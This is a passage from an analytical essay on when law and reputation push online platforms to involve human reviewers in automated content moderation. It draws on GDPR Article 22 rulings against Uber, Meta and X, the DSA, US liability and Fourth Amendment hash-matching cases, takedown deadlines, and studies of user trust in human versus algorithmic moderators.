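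Having a person confirm each decision is not necessarily enough. The EDPB's predecessor required involvement that was "not a token review" in its 2017 guidelines, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to ride-hailing companies in April 2023. Drivers for Uber and Ola wanted to know how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores, and some wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the suspected fraud before the deactivations. The court thought this review was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had not been able to give their side.

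These rulings concerned the right to information about automated decisions, so the court did not have to decide whether Uber could lawfully use them. The Dutch data protection authority addressed that question in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's information rules (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

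A driver whose account is closed loses their work, which is worse than most sanctions social media users face. But the legal test for human involvement is the same, and platforms should expect to have to prove they meet it. Uber lost on this point in 2023 largely because it could not describe its reviewers. Meta had the same problem in Ghent with most of its sanctions against a politician. A platform that wants to rely on its reviewers needs a record of who looked at the case, what they saw and whether they could have decided otherwise. Identical "confirmed" entries would be poor evidence, especially given the experiments on how readily people defer to machines.

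### Which effects are significant

A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, for example by cancelling a contract. "Similarly significant" is much vaguer. Under the guidelines that the Amsterdam court used, the effects must be great or important enough to deserve attention. A decision might qualify because it could substantially affect a person's circumstances or choices, has lasting effects, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

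On 3 June 2024, the Ghent Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Meta had deleted several of a politician's posts, put warnings on his Facebook page and reduced the number of people who saw his posts. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that the court found only the reduced reach significant enough for Article 22, because a politician depends on spreading his message.

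The reduction in reach was a more serious setback for the politician than losing one post, even though demoted posts stay up, because it affected whatever he published for most of 2021. He had to buy advertisements to reach people who already followed him, and the court awarded him damages for that cost.

The Amsterdam court found the restriction on Mekić's account significant even though it lasted only five days. He used the account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court also considered that if X reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, he might face a criminal complaint in the United States or be refused entry there. This second reason is weaker because X denied having reported him, and the same judgment held that Mekić had not shown otherwise. Another court could easily find that a five-day search restriction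 with no association with child abuse was only a nuisance.

In both cases, the answer depends on the user as well as the sanction. This is difficult for a platform because its classifier processes the post and usually lacks information about whether the author makes a living from the account. The platform can use signals such as business accounts, payments to creators and audience size to send some cases to a human reviewer first. These signals will miss some people, so the platform also needs a way for users to explain how a restriction affects them.

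### What the exceptions require

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

A platform can argue that the contract exception covers its moderation because users accept terms that forbid certain content, and it could not enforce those terms across billions of posts without software. But anyone relying on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards under Article 22(3), including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Meta's contract argument failed in Ghent because no person had taken part in reducing the politician's reach and he had no way to challenge it. The exception allows a platform to leave human review until after the decision, but the platform must still make it available.

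Explicit consent is a poor basis for moderation. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when people have to consent to join a dominant network. They can also withdraw consent at any time, as spammers presumably would to avoid moderation.

Rules on sensitive data narrow the exceptions further. If a decision uses data that reveal, for example, a person's health, religion or political opinions, Article 22(4) requires either explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Posts often contain such information. In the consultation on the EDPB's guidelines, platforms worried, among other things, about how far this rule extends to opinions that merely appear in a post.

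Users must also receive a useful explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or authority must weigh that claim.

Mekić's case shows how much data protection law can help a user. The district court faulted X for failing to tell him that it had restricted his account and for answering his later questions inadequately, but not for restricting the account while it investigated. It ordered X to supply the information or pay €4,000 a day. X then released notes from Guano, its internal log of actions taken on accounts, with large parts blacked out. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely rejected X's reasons for the redactions after reading the full notes itself, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy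 Case Law Blog* (2026). X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, but had to give the dates.

Such a log may show a user whether a person ever looked at the account, which a standard notice seldom makes clear. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the appeal ruling applied the existing right of access without reinterpreting it. If so, users elsewhere in the EU should be able to make similar requests, though a court in another country could weigh the trade secrets differently.

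### Whether the Digital Services Act authorises automated moderation

The remaining exception, for automated decisions authorised by law, has the largest consequences for platforms. If the DSA counts as such a law, a platform could let software make significant decisions without relying on a contract or consent. Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR requires the authorising law to contain suitable measures to protect people's rights.

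The EDPB moved towards this position after consulting on its September 2025 draft. Of the 33 contributions it received, 18 came from companies and business associations. Business contributors focused on practical issues, particularly Article 22, and several respondents objected to applying that article to the automated removal of illegal content. NGOs wanted stricter data protection, especially for profiling and children, and clear limits on surveillance technology.

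In its report on the consultation, the EDPB says it changed the guidelines to recognise that content moderation is of substantial public interest and that the DSA provides suitable safeguards under Article 22(2)(b). Substantial public interest is also the condition for using sensitive data, so the final guidelines offer platforms an answer to objections about both automated decisions and sensitive data. In the guidelines, the EDPB also acknowledges that detecting illegal content often requires personal data, and that preventing misuse of the reporting system may require a platform to identify people who report content.

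The text of the DSA gives this view some support. It requires disclosure when software handles a report, which would be odd if automated decisions were generally unlawful, and it bars solely automated decisions only at the complaint stage. It also gives users a statement of reasons, a complaint procedure and access to an out-of-court dispute body. If a person had to approve every significant removal first, some plainly illegal content would stay up longer.

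However, a duty to disclose a practice does not authorise it. The DSA expressly leaves the GDPR in force, and the EDPB regards the two laws as having equal rank. When the draft came out, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) stressed that any use of personal data to comply with the DSA still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

The scope of the authorisation is also uncertain. The EDPB placed its statement in the part of the guidelines on notices, which concern illegal content. Platforms also remove much legal content that breaks their own rules, such as nudity or spam. It is hard to see a substantial public interest in enforcing one company's preferences about which photographs to allow. Micro and small companies have a further problem because their users lack the complaint procedure, which is one of the main safeguards.

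The dispute over whether Article 20(6) requires a person to be involved in each complaint also matters here. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice indicated that a law authorising automated decisions must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result. If people only have to supervise the complaint system, the DSA does not guarantee human intervention. A platform that lets software reject complaints therefore weakens the best argument for letting software make the original decisions. It can rely on a generous reading of the Act for one of these practices, but it would be rash to do so for both.

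The authorisation argument is fairly strong for illegal content on a larger platform that gives each complainant a human reviewer, but much weaker for breaches of house rules. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they make a fine less likely for a platform that follows them, since the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR. The Ghent judgment offers no guidance on this point because Meta imposed the sanctions at issue in 2021, before the DSA existed.

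### The United Kingdom's new test and the EU's proposed one

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

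The larger change is that significant automated decisions are now generally lawful in the UK without a contract, consent or special authorisation. The company must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. That could matter a good deal in moderation, because a system that demotes posts about vaccines or a religious dispute may well be using such data.

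The UK regulator's guidance on content moderation dates from February 2024, so it describes the old test. Its approach to significance is still useful because the new articles keep that condition. A service has to consider how a decision affects the particular user, including whether the user earns an income on the service. The guidance on when a service may use automated decisions needs to be read alongside the new Act.

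The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. The new Article 22 would list the circumstances in which companies may make significant automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would help platforms, because at present a user can argue that automation was convenient rather than necessary. Users would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The old wording was still in force in October 2026, so platforms should design their processes around it.

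### Three decisions put through the test

A woman writes an angry comment under a football club's post. A classifier scores it as harassment, and the platform hides it without anyone reading it. This is a solely automated decision, but its effect on her is slight. If deleting a politician's posts did not have a significant effect in the Ghent case, hiding her comment almost certainly doesn't. The platform can hide it without human review, although she can still complain under the DSA.

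A strike for the comment could contribute to a later penalty. Meta reduced the Belgian politician's reach partly because of earlier strikes against his page. If several automated strikes lead to a suspension, a reviewer who only counts them has not considered all the relevant information. The reviewer needs to see the comments and be able to cancel strikes that were wrong.

**Reduced reach for a professional account.** A self-employed life-drawing teacher finds most of her students through her account. Software misclassifies her drawings as sexual images and halves her reach for three weeks. No person reviews the drawings. She can point to the Mekić and Ghent rulings and show her lost bookings, so the effect is probably significant.

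The platform would struggle to rely on the DSA here, since her drawings are legal and at most break the platform's own rules. It could try the contract exception, but only if it told her about the restriction and let her appeal to a person. In the UK it would not need an exception unless the system used sensitive data, but it would still have to give her much the same safeguards. In both places, it would be better to have a competent reviewer look at the drawings, which would take about a minute, before restricting an account that is visibly used for work.

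In one hypothetical case, software links a man's account to a fraud network and permanently closes it. The ban ends his contract with the platform, which is a legal effect, so he need not prove that the account was important to him. The platform adds a reviewer, who sees a risk score and a button marked "confirm" but none of the messages behind the score. After the Uber ruling, that review would probably not count, so the ban would still be solely automated.

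The DSA does not clearly support a permanent ban either. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period, and after a warning and a case-by-case assessment. A permanent ban goes further. The platform may still have to act at once if the man is defrauding people. It could block the account provisionally, tell him why, and have a qualified person examine the evidence and his reply before making the ban permanent. The provisional block is itself an automated decision, so the review cannot wait for weeks. Mekić's restriction was significant after five days, even though he could still use his account.

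## How liability rules reward or punish human review

Data protection law gives platforms a reason to have people look at posts, but liability law sometimes discourages it. Rules that never mention human reviewers can still determine whether a platform uses them, because the rules attach consequences to what its staff have seen or how fast it acts.

### When looking creates knowledge

In October 1994 an anonymous user posted on Money Talk, a bulletin board on the American online service Prodigy, accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel. American law held newspapers responsible for the libels they printed, but bookshops only for those they knew or should have known about. In 1991 a federal court had treated Prodigy's competitor CompuServe like a bookshop, because CompuServe had no chance to review the disputed newsletter before it appeared.

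Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court concluded that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. The service received about 60,000 messages a day and could not have read them all, so moderation had made it liable for messages its moderators never saw. This left Prodigy more exposed to liability than CompuServe, which had exercised less editorial control.

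Congress reversed this result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and a service can remove material in good faith without becoming liable for the removal. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the immunity applies even after someone has told the service about a defamatory post. The court reasoned that services would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about. Having a person review users' posts therefore neither raises nor lowers an American platform's liability for most civil claims over those posts.

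Section 230 does not cover copyright, where a service's liability still depends partly on what it knows. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a service that stores material "at the direction of a user" can avoid damages if it does not know of an infringement and promptly removes or blocks the material once it does. A service also counts as knowing if it is aware of facts that make the infringement obvious, which is called "red-flag" knowledge.

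LiveJournal, a blogging service, hosted a celebrity gossip community whose moderators read every submission and published about a third. Most were volunteers, but LiveJournal employed their leader. Mavrix, a photo agency, found 20 of its pictures there and sued. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned a ruling in LiveJournal's favour. It held that a jury could find that LiveJournal had published the pictures itself if the moderators were acting as its agents. Some of the pictures carried a watermark with the agency's web address, so whoever approved them might also have had red-flag knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that made the infringement obvious.

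The ruling is too narrow to show that software is safer than people, although a cautious lawyer could read it that way. The court was troubled by moderators who picked the most interesting gossip, but it accepted that a service may screen posts for infringement or pornography. A year later, in *Ventura Content v. Motherless*, it protected a pornography site whose owner looked through uploads to remove child abuse images. In 2025 the Second Circuit, in New York, held that the video site Vimeo did not acquire red-flag knowledge merely because employees had watched videos containing well-known songs, because an ordinary employee can't be expected to know whether the uploader had a licence. Reviewing posts to remove the bad ones is therefore fairly safe in the United States, but choosing which ones deserve publication is riskier. A platform that does both would do well to give the jobs to different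 people.

Article 6 of the EU's DSA, which continues a rule from 2000, covers every kind of illegal content. A hosting service is not liable for content it does not know to be illegal, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The service must also remain neutral, and it loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of the content. Companies worried that moderation would itself count as an active role.

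The Court of Justice addressed part of that worry in 2021, in joined cases against YouTube and the file-hosting company Cyando. It held that using software to detect infringing videos did not make YouTube's role active, and that a service does not lose the exemption through general awareness of infringement, but must know of specific illegal content. Article 7 of the DSA now goes further, providing that a service does not lose the exemption solely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently, whether it uses human investigators or software.

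Article 7 protects the search but not what the platform does with the results. If a reviewer opens a beheading video, recognises it and leaves it up, the platform knows about it and can be liable. A mistaken judgement is harder to classify. Suppose a reviewer reads an accusation of embezzlement, finds it plausible and leaves it up, and a court later rules it defamatory. The Court of Justice said in the YouTube case that a notice must let the platform see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. By that standard, the review probably didn't give the platform knowledge of the defamation, though a court could disagree.

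Platforms can't stay ignorant of illegal content for long by refusing to look, because under Article 16 of the DSA a sufficiently clear user report gives them knowledge whether or not anyone reads it. The greater danger is therefore that reviewers will remove too much, rather than that platforms will avoid human review. A platform is rarely exposed to damages when a reviewer wrongly removes a lawful post, but it might be when a reviewer leaves up an illegal one.

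### Opening a file before reporting it

In the United States, what the police may do with a file containing child sexual abuse material can depend on whether a platform employee has opened it. Federal law requires platforms to report such material once they know of it, but not to search for it. Platforms send these reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police.

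The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files, but it does not bind private companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant to search beyond it.

Two Supreme Court cases set limits on what the government can search without a warrant after a private search. In *Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express staff found white powder in a damaged parcel and called federal agents. The agents could reopen the parcel without a warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance. In *Walter* (1980), people who had received a parcel of films by mistake read the explicit labels on the boxes but could not make out the images on the film. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector, which required a warrant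 because it went beyond the private search.

Courts disagree over whether a hash match should be treated as equivalent to opening the file. In 2015, Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account to images that employees had earlier classified as child abuse. Google automatically reported the attachments to NCMEC, and nobody at either organization opened them. A San Diego officer opened them without a warrant, then used what he saw to obtain warrants for the account and Wilson's home. The trial court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

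In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Judge Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit, vacated Wilson's conviction. Google's report gave only a category for the images, so the officer learned much more by looking at them. Berzon also reasoned that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a Google employee who had viewed someone else's copy of an image had not searched Wilson's email.

The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) had decided the other way, reasoning that hash matching is so accurate that an officer who opens a matched file learns nothing new. The Second Circuit sided with Wilson in *Maher* (2024), holding that an officer still needs a warrant to open the file, though the match may well justify one.

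The split widened in 2026. In March the Fourth Circuit required a warrant in *United States v. Lowers* (Thacker and King, 2026). Google had matched 156 files and its staff had opened 31, but a detective opened at least three that they had not. In July the Eleventh Circuit held that no warrant was needed in *United States v. Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026). Judge Newsom rejected the comparison of a hash to a label because software computes the hash from the same ones and zeros that produce the picture. The opinion cites an estimate that the chance of two different files sharing a hash is below one in a billion.

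That is persuasive for exact matching, where any change to a file changes its hash. But many platforms also use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that recognises altered copies and occasionally matches two different pictures. In *Lowers*, Google's affidavit mentioned matches with "very similar" images, and the government had offered no evidence of how often such matches were wrong. Better evidence might settle that part of the dispute, but it would not answer Berzon's argument about personal rights, which applies even to a perfect match.

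The U.S. Supreme Court could decide the question in a Wisconsin case. Snapchat used PhotoDNA to detect a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account, and nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC watched it before the report reached Wisconsin's justice department. The state's highest court ruled in January 2026 that the police needed no warrant. In their *Brief in Opposition* for the state, Kaul, Conway and Blimling (2026) concede that courts conflict but argue that the appeal is premature because Gasper's prosecution is unfinished. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed the petition for discussion on 28 September 2026.

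#### What happens to unopened reports

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* is based on interviews with 66 people from platforms, law enforcement and civil society. The reporting form has a box marked "File Viewed by Company". If the platform leaves it blank, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) cannot open the file, and the police may need a warrant. Some officers have spent time getting a warrant and then found that the file was a widely shared meme, which was illegal but had been posted in outrage or as a bad joke.

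Platforms may understandably leave some flagged files unopened because they lack staff or want to spare employees another look at a known picture of a child being abused. A 2024 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory describes a company that switched on PhotoDNA and, within 90 minutes, had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its moderators for eight months.

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, half of them from Facebook. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports containing more than 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The totals are not directly comparable, because NCMEC has since let platforms combine related incidents in one report.

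A platform pays for the reviewer who opens a file, but the police get most of the benefit. The platform loses nothing if a prosecution fails, but it can be fined for deliberately failing to report child sexual abuse material, and Congress raised the maximum fine to $1 million in 2024. In the study's example, a platform finds an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. The safe course is to report it, so investigators receive many doubtful reports.

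Congress could not easily solve this by ordering platforms to use human reviewers. If a law compels a company to search users' files, courts may treat the company as a government agent that needs a warrant. The Stanford researchers think the reporting system would effectively collapse if courts took that view. An order to open files that software has already flagged would be narrower than an order to scan every account, but defence lawyers would surely make the same argument against it.

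So far, when a provider has not opened a file, the usual result has been delay rather than an acquittal. The San Diego task force now gets a warrant whenever the provider has not viewed the images. The Fourth Circuit allowed the evidence against Lowers because investigators had found it months later, after several other steps, and the Second Circuit upheld Maher's conviction because the police had acted in good faith.

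A platform has the strongest reason to open a file when a classifier has found an image that no person has seen before. In *Brillhart*, Newsom relied on an employee's earlier look at the same picture and left open whether a private search needs human involvement at all. A platform that reports a new image unopened therefore can't count on even the more permissive courts. It also may not know which state a prosecution will take place in, so a policy of opening only the files the local court requires would be hard to run.

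### Removal deadlines

A short deadline leaves less time for human judgement, but a platform needs less judgement when someone else has already decided that the content is illegal.

Under the EU terrorist content regulation, a hosting service must remove content within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority. The authority has already made the legal decision, so the service mainly needs someone available at all hours to carry it out. A service that has never received an order normally gets information about the procedure at least 12 hours before its first one. A service is excused if technical or operational problems make compliance impossible. Persistent failure to comply can bring a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

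EU member states had issued at least 349 removal orders for terrorist content by the end of 2023, according to the European Commission's 2024 report on the terrorist content regulation. That is few enough for a person to read each one. One hour still leaves very little time to review an order that seems mistaken, such as one covering a news report about an attack. Platforms make most automated removals of terrorist content without an order, and the regulation's human oversight clause applies to those removals.

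The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without a person's consent, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from that person. No court or authority has examined the claim, so the platform must assess it. A reviewer can check whether the image is intimate and the request is complete, but can rarely establish whether the person consented to publication.

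The penalties discourage platforms from trying human review. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, and platforms face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it does not require the platform to hear from the person who posted it.

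Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a removal request is false. Refusing it carries a 5% chance of a $53,088 penalty, an expected cost of about $2,650. Keeping one post online is worth almost nothing to the company, so it would remove the post. Forty-eight hours is plenty of time for a person to review the request, but the platform gains little if that person doubts it. This helps victims, who can suffer badly from every extra hour a picture stays online, but harms people whose lawful pictures attract false requests.

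The FTC told platforms in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) to be ready to demonstrate compliance, and suggested giving every request a tracking number. By then it was already monitoring compliance and investigating violations. A platform that refuses a request after human review should record its reasons as carefully as it records its removals.

India has the shortest limits for requests from individuals. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* reports that platforms now have 3 hours instead of 36 to act on a court order or a reasoned government notice. The limit for intimate images published without consent and for sexual deepfakes fell from 24 hours to 2. Aryan's *Govt toughens rules on AI content, mandates 3-hour takedown timeline* reports that both limits have applied since 20 February 2026.

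Indian law otherwise gives platforms little reason to worry that human review will make them liable. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform loses immunity for knowing about illegal content only if it has received a court order or government notice. But a platform that misses the new three-hour deadline for removing content also risks losing its immunity. Three hours may be enough time to delete a post but too little for a lawyer to determine whether an order wrongly covers satire. Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* raises concerns about due process, free expression and whether platforms can comply.

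The two-hour limit is harder to reconcile with human review, because it runs from a complaint that no official has examined. A platform would need reviewers at every hour of the day, in many languages. Software that removes the image as soon as the complaint arrives is much cheaper. India separately requires human oversight of detection tools, but that requirement does not extend the two-hour limit.

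### Whether automated moderation is the platform's own speech

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restrict how large platforms moderate users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back for further analysis and left in place the injunctions against the laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) explains. The majority also indicated that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own rules to compile a feed from other people's posts. The First Amendment then protects those choices, and a state may not override them merely to balance the opinions presented.

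Justice Barrett, whom the law firm Perkins Coie calls the decisive fifth vote on this point, questioned how far that protection extends to software. She wrote that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the Constitution protects the decision because the algorithm is carrying out their choice, even if it does most of the deleting "without a person in the loop" (quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy).

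Barrett was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model determine what that means, because a person may not have chosen to exclude a particular opinion. Justice Alito, who did not join the majority's opinion, also asked whether AI decisions that even the developers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

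Barrett's first example resembles the argument about parameters that X lost in Amsterdam under data protection law. For Barrett, it can be enough for constitutional protection that humans wrote the rule. A platform could therefore claim that protection for a removal in the United States, even though the same removal would count as solely automated in Europe because humans were too little involved.

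Lower courts have since used the open question against platforms, mostly in cases about recommendations. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that a court relied on that question when it refused to dismiss the District of Columbia's case against Meta. A New York judge ruled similarly in that state's case against TikTok, because the complaint concerned feeds built from users' behaviour rather than the company's editorial choices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew on Barrett's concurrence in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. None of these rulings decides whether a platform is expressing its views when AI removes posts under its rules.

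Winning that argument could also expose platforms to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. The Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that a constitutional right to select other people's speech doesn't make that speech the platform's own. The objection is a good one, since Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that, like Prodigy, exercised editorial control.

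A platform that wants to defend its moderation as speech would sensibly invest in the people who write its rules. They should define "hateful" in some detail, test whether the model follows that definition, and keep records of the definition and the tests. Hiring more front-line reviewers would add little if the case already fits Barrett's first example.

The table shows which way each rule pushes a platform, leaving aside any express duty to use a reviewer.

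| Rule | Why a person's involvement matters | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Immunity for most civil claims does not depend on whether anyone looked | Neutral |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US) | Staff who select posts for publication may cost the service its protection; those who only screen out bad posts rarely do | Against human selection; mostly neutral on screening |
| DSA, Articles 6 and 7 (EU) | Looking is safe, but leaving up plainly illegal content after seeing it is not | Neutral on review; towards removal in doubtful cases |
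| Private search doctrine (US) | Police can open a file without a warrant if an employee viewed it first; courts differ on hash matches | For human review, though the police get most of the benefit |
| Terrorist content regulation, one hour (EU) | An authority has already decided; someone must be available to act | For staff on call, with little room for judgement |
| Take It Down Act, 48 hours (US) | There is time to review, but only refusal risks a penalty | Towards removal on request |
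| India's 2026 limits, two and three hours | There is hardly time to assess a complaint or question an order | Towards automation |
| *Moody v. NetChoice* (US) | Protection may depend on people having chosen what the software enforces | For people who write and supervise rules, not for review of every post |

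## Judging where reputation calls for a person

Even where the law allows software to decide alone, a platform can lose advertisers, users or staff over the results. Whether that risk justifies involving a person depends on who is complaining and what they want. Many critics care more about getting a different decision than about who makes it.

### Advertisers and the press

Advertisers can put the most direct pressure on a platform because they can stop paying almost at once. In March 2017, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson stopped spending on YouTube because they worried that their advertisements were appearing next to offensive videos. PepsiCo, Starbucks and Walmart followed. YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, lost $26 billion in market value that week, according to Business Standard's *YouTube's better than TV pitch undermined by offensive video*.

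After journalists reported in November 2017 on disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children, more advertisers left. YouTube responded on 4 December by promising a team of more than 10,000 people (Chan, 2017, *YouTube Is Hiring Hundreds of People*).

In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, promised that Google would raise the total number of people working on content that might break its rules to over 10,000 in 2018. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the total included existing staff and could include people who never review a video. Chan notes that nobody outside the company knew how many such staff YouTube already had. In the same post, Wojcicki estimated that the software YouTube had introduced in June had done work that would have taken 180,000 people working full time. YouTube was automating while it hired people, but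 the headlines were about the hiring.

Advertisers mostly wanted assurance about the videos next to their own brands. YouTube offered it in January 2018, shortly after being criticized for reacting slowly when one of its stars, Logan Paul, posted a video of an apparent suicide victim. Fox Business' *YouTube Subjecting All 'Preferred' Content to Human Review* reports that people would watch every second of Google Preferred, a selection of popular channels on which advertisers pay extra to appear. They would also approve each new video from these channels before it could carry the premium advertisements. The approval covered the advertising, so a video could apparently be online before anyone had checked it.

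About a year after the first withdrawals, CNN found advertisements still running on videos that promoted Nazism and paedophilia, according to Tubefilter. The new reviewers may have done their job well, since Google Preferred drew on only the most popular 5% of channels.

Advertisers are also less able to act together than they were. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, through which large advertisers agreed on standards for the content their ads could appear beside, closed in August 2024, days after X sued it. A platform that hired reviewers only to please advertisers has less reason to keep them if advertisers become less likely to leave together.

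### Creators, ordinary users and staff

Popular video creators can take their audience elsewhere, so platforms listen to them. In 2017 many YouTube creators complained that software was wrongly cutting off their advertising income. One such decision, in October, affected a charity video by the well-known creator Casey Neistat. YouTube promised more advertising reviewers, who would in theory keep a check on the software, according to Gutelle (2017). Creators could already appeal, but appeals took time, and a video can earn much of its money in its first few days.

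An ordinary user who leaves Facebook costs Meta very little but loses touch with friends or customers. Such users have influence mainly when many complain at once, or when a journalist or campaign group takes up their case.

A company's own staff can embarrass it. In June 2020 hundreds of Facebook employees stopped work for a day because Mark Zuckerberg had left up a post by President Trump about the protests over George Floyd's death. The most senior person at the company had already reviewed the post, and the employees objected to his decision. Employees can also bring a particular case to a reviewer's attention, which helps people who happen to know an employee, such as the journalist in the account ban case described below.

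### Standards and boards that platforms accept

Some platforms have publicly agreed to follow outside standards. In May 2018 EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and other groups published the Santa Clara Principles, which ask companies to report how many posts they remove, explain each removal and offer appeals (Intellectual Property Watch's *New Guidelines For Tech Companies To Be Transparent, Accountable* (2018)). The original appeals principle calls for review by a person or panel that took no part in the first decision. Companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter endorsed the principles, but this gave users no new right to enforce them.

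Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018 amid widespread condemnation over hate speech, privacy and arbitrary removals. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has carried out 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board has made. In one of the Board's early cases, Meta's software had deleted a post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples. Meta later made the software better at recognising such posts and sent some of them to human reviewers instead of deleting them.

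The Board can therefore get Meta to add human review where no law requires it. But as Douek points out in *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, it has power over Meta only as long as Meta allows it. No other platform has joined, and most have had little incentive to, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*.

### Whether people trust human moderators more

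Campaigns for human review often assume that users trust a person more than a machine. Experiments give this assumption surprisingly little support.

In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a post containing either hate speech or profanity and learned that a moderator had removed it. Some read that the moderator was an employee called John, Joost or Pedro, and others that it was an algorithm called ModerHate. The removal notice either gave no reason, linked to the platform's guidelines, or stated the specific reason. Participants then rated the removal on seven-point scales.

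When the notice gave no reason, participants rated the human 0.07 points lower than the algorithm for trust and 0.02 points lower for the fairness of the outcome. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. They also rated the human 0.35 points lower for transparency. When the notice stated the specific reason, they rated the human roughly 0.2 points higher for trust, a small difference on a seven-point scale.

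The type of content affected how fair people thought the removal was, but not whether they preferred a human or an algorithm as moderator. Participants rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points fairer than the removal of profanity. Gonçalves and colleagues had expected people to prefer a human for hate speech, which takes more judgement to recognise, but found no such effect. However, both posts were clear cases and the moderator always got them right, so people may react differently when an algorithm deletes a joke by mistake.

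*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) used more contentious posts. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users four posts each on subjects such as vaccination and racism, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove the post or leave it up. Each participant saw one decision attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about each decision, which together gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

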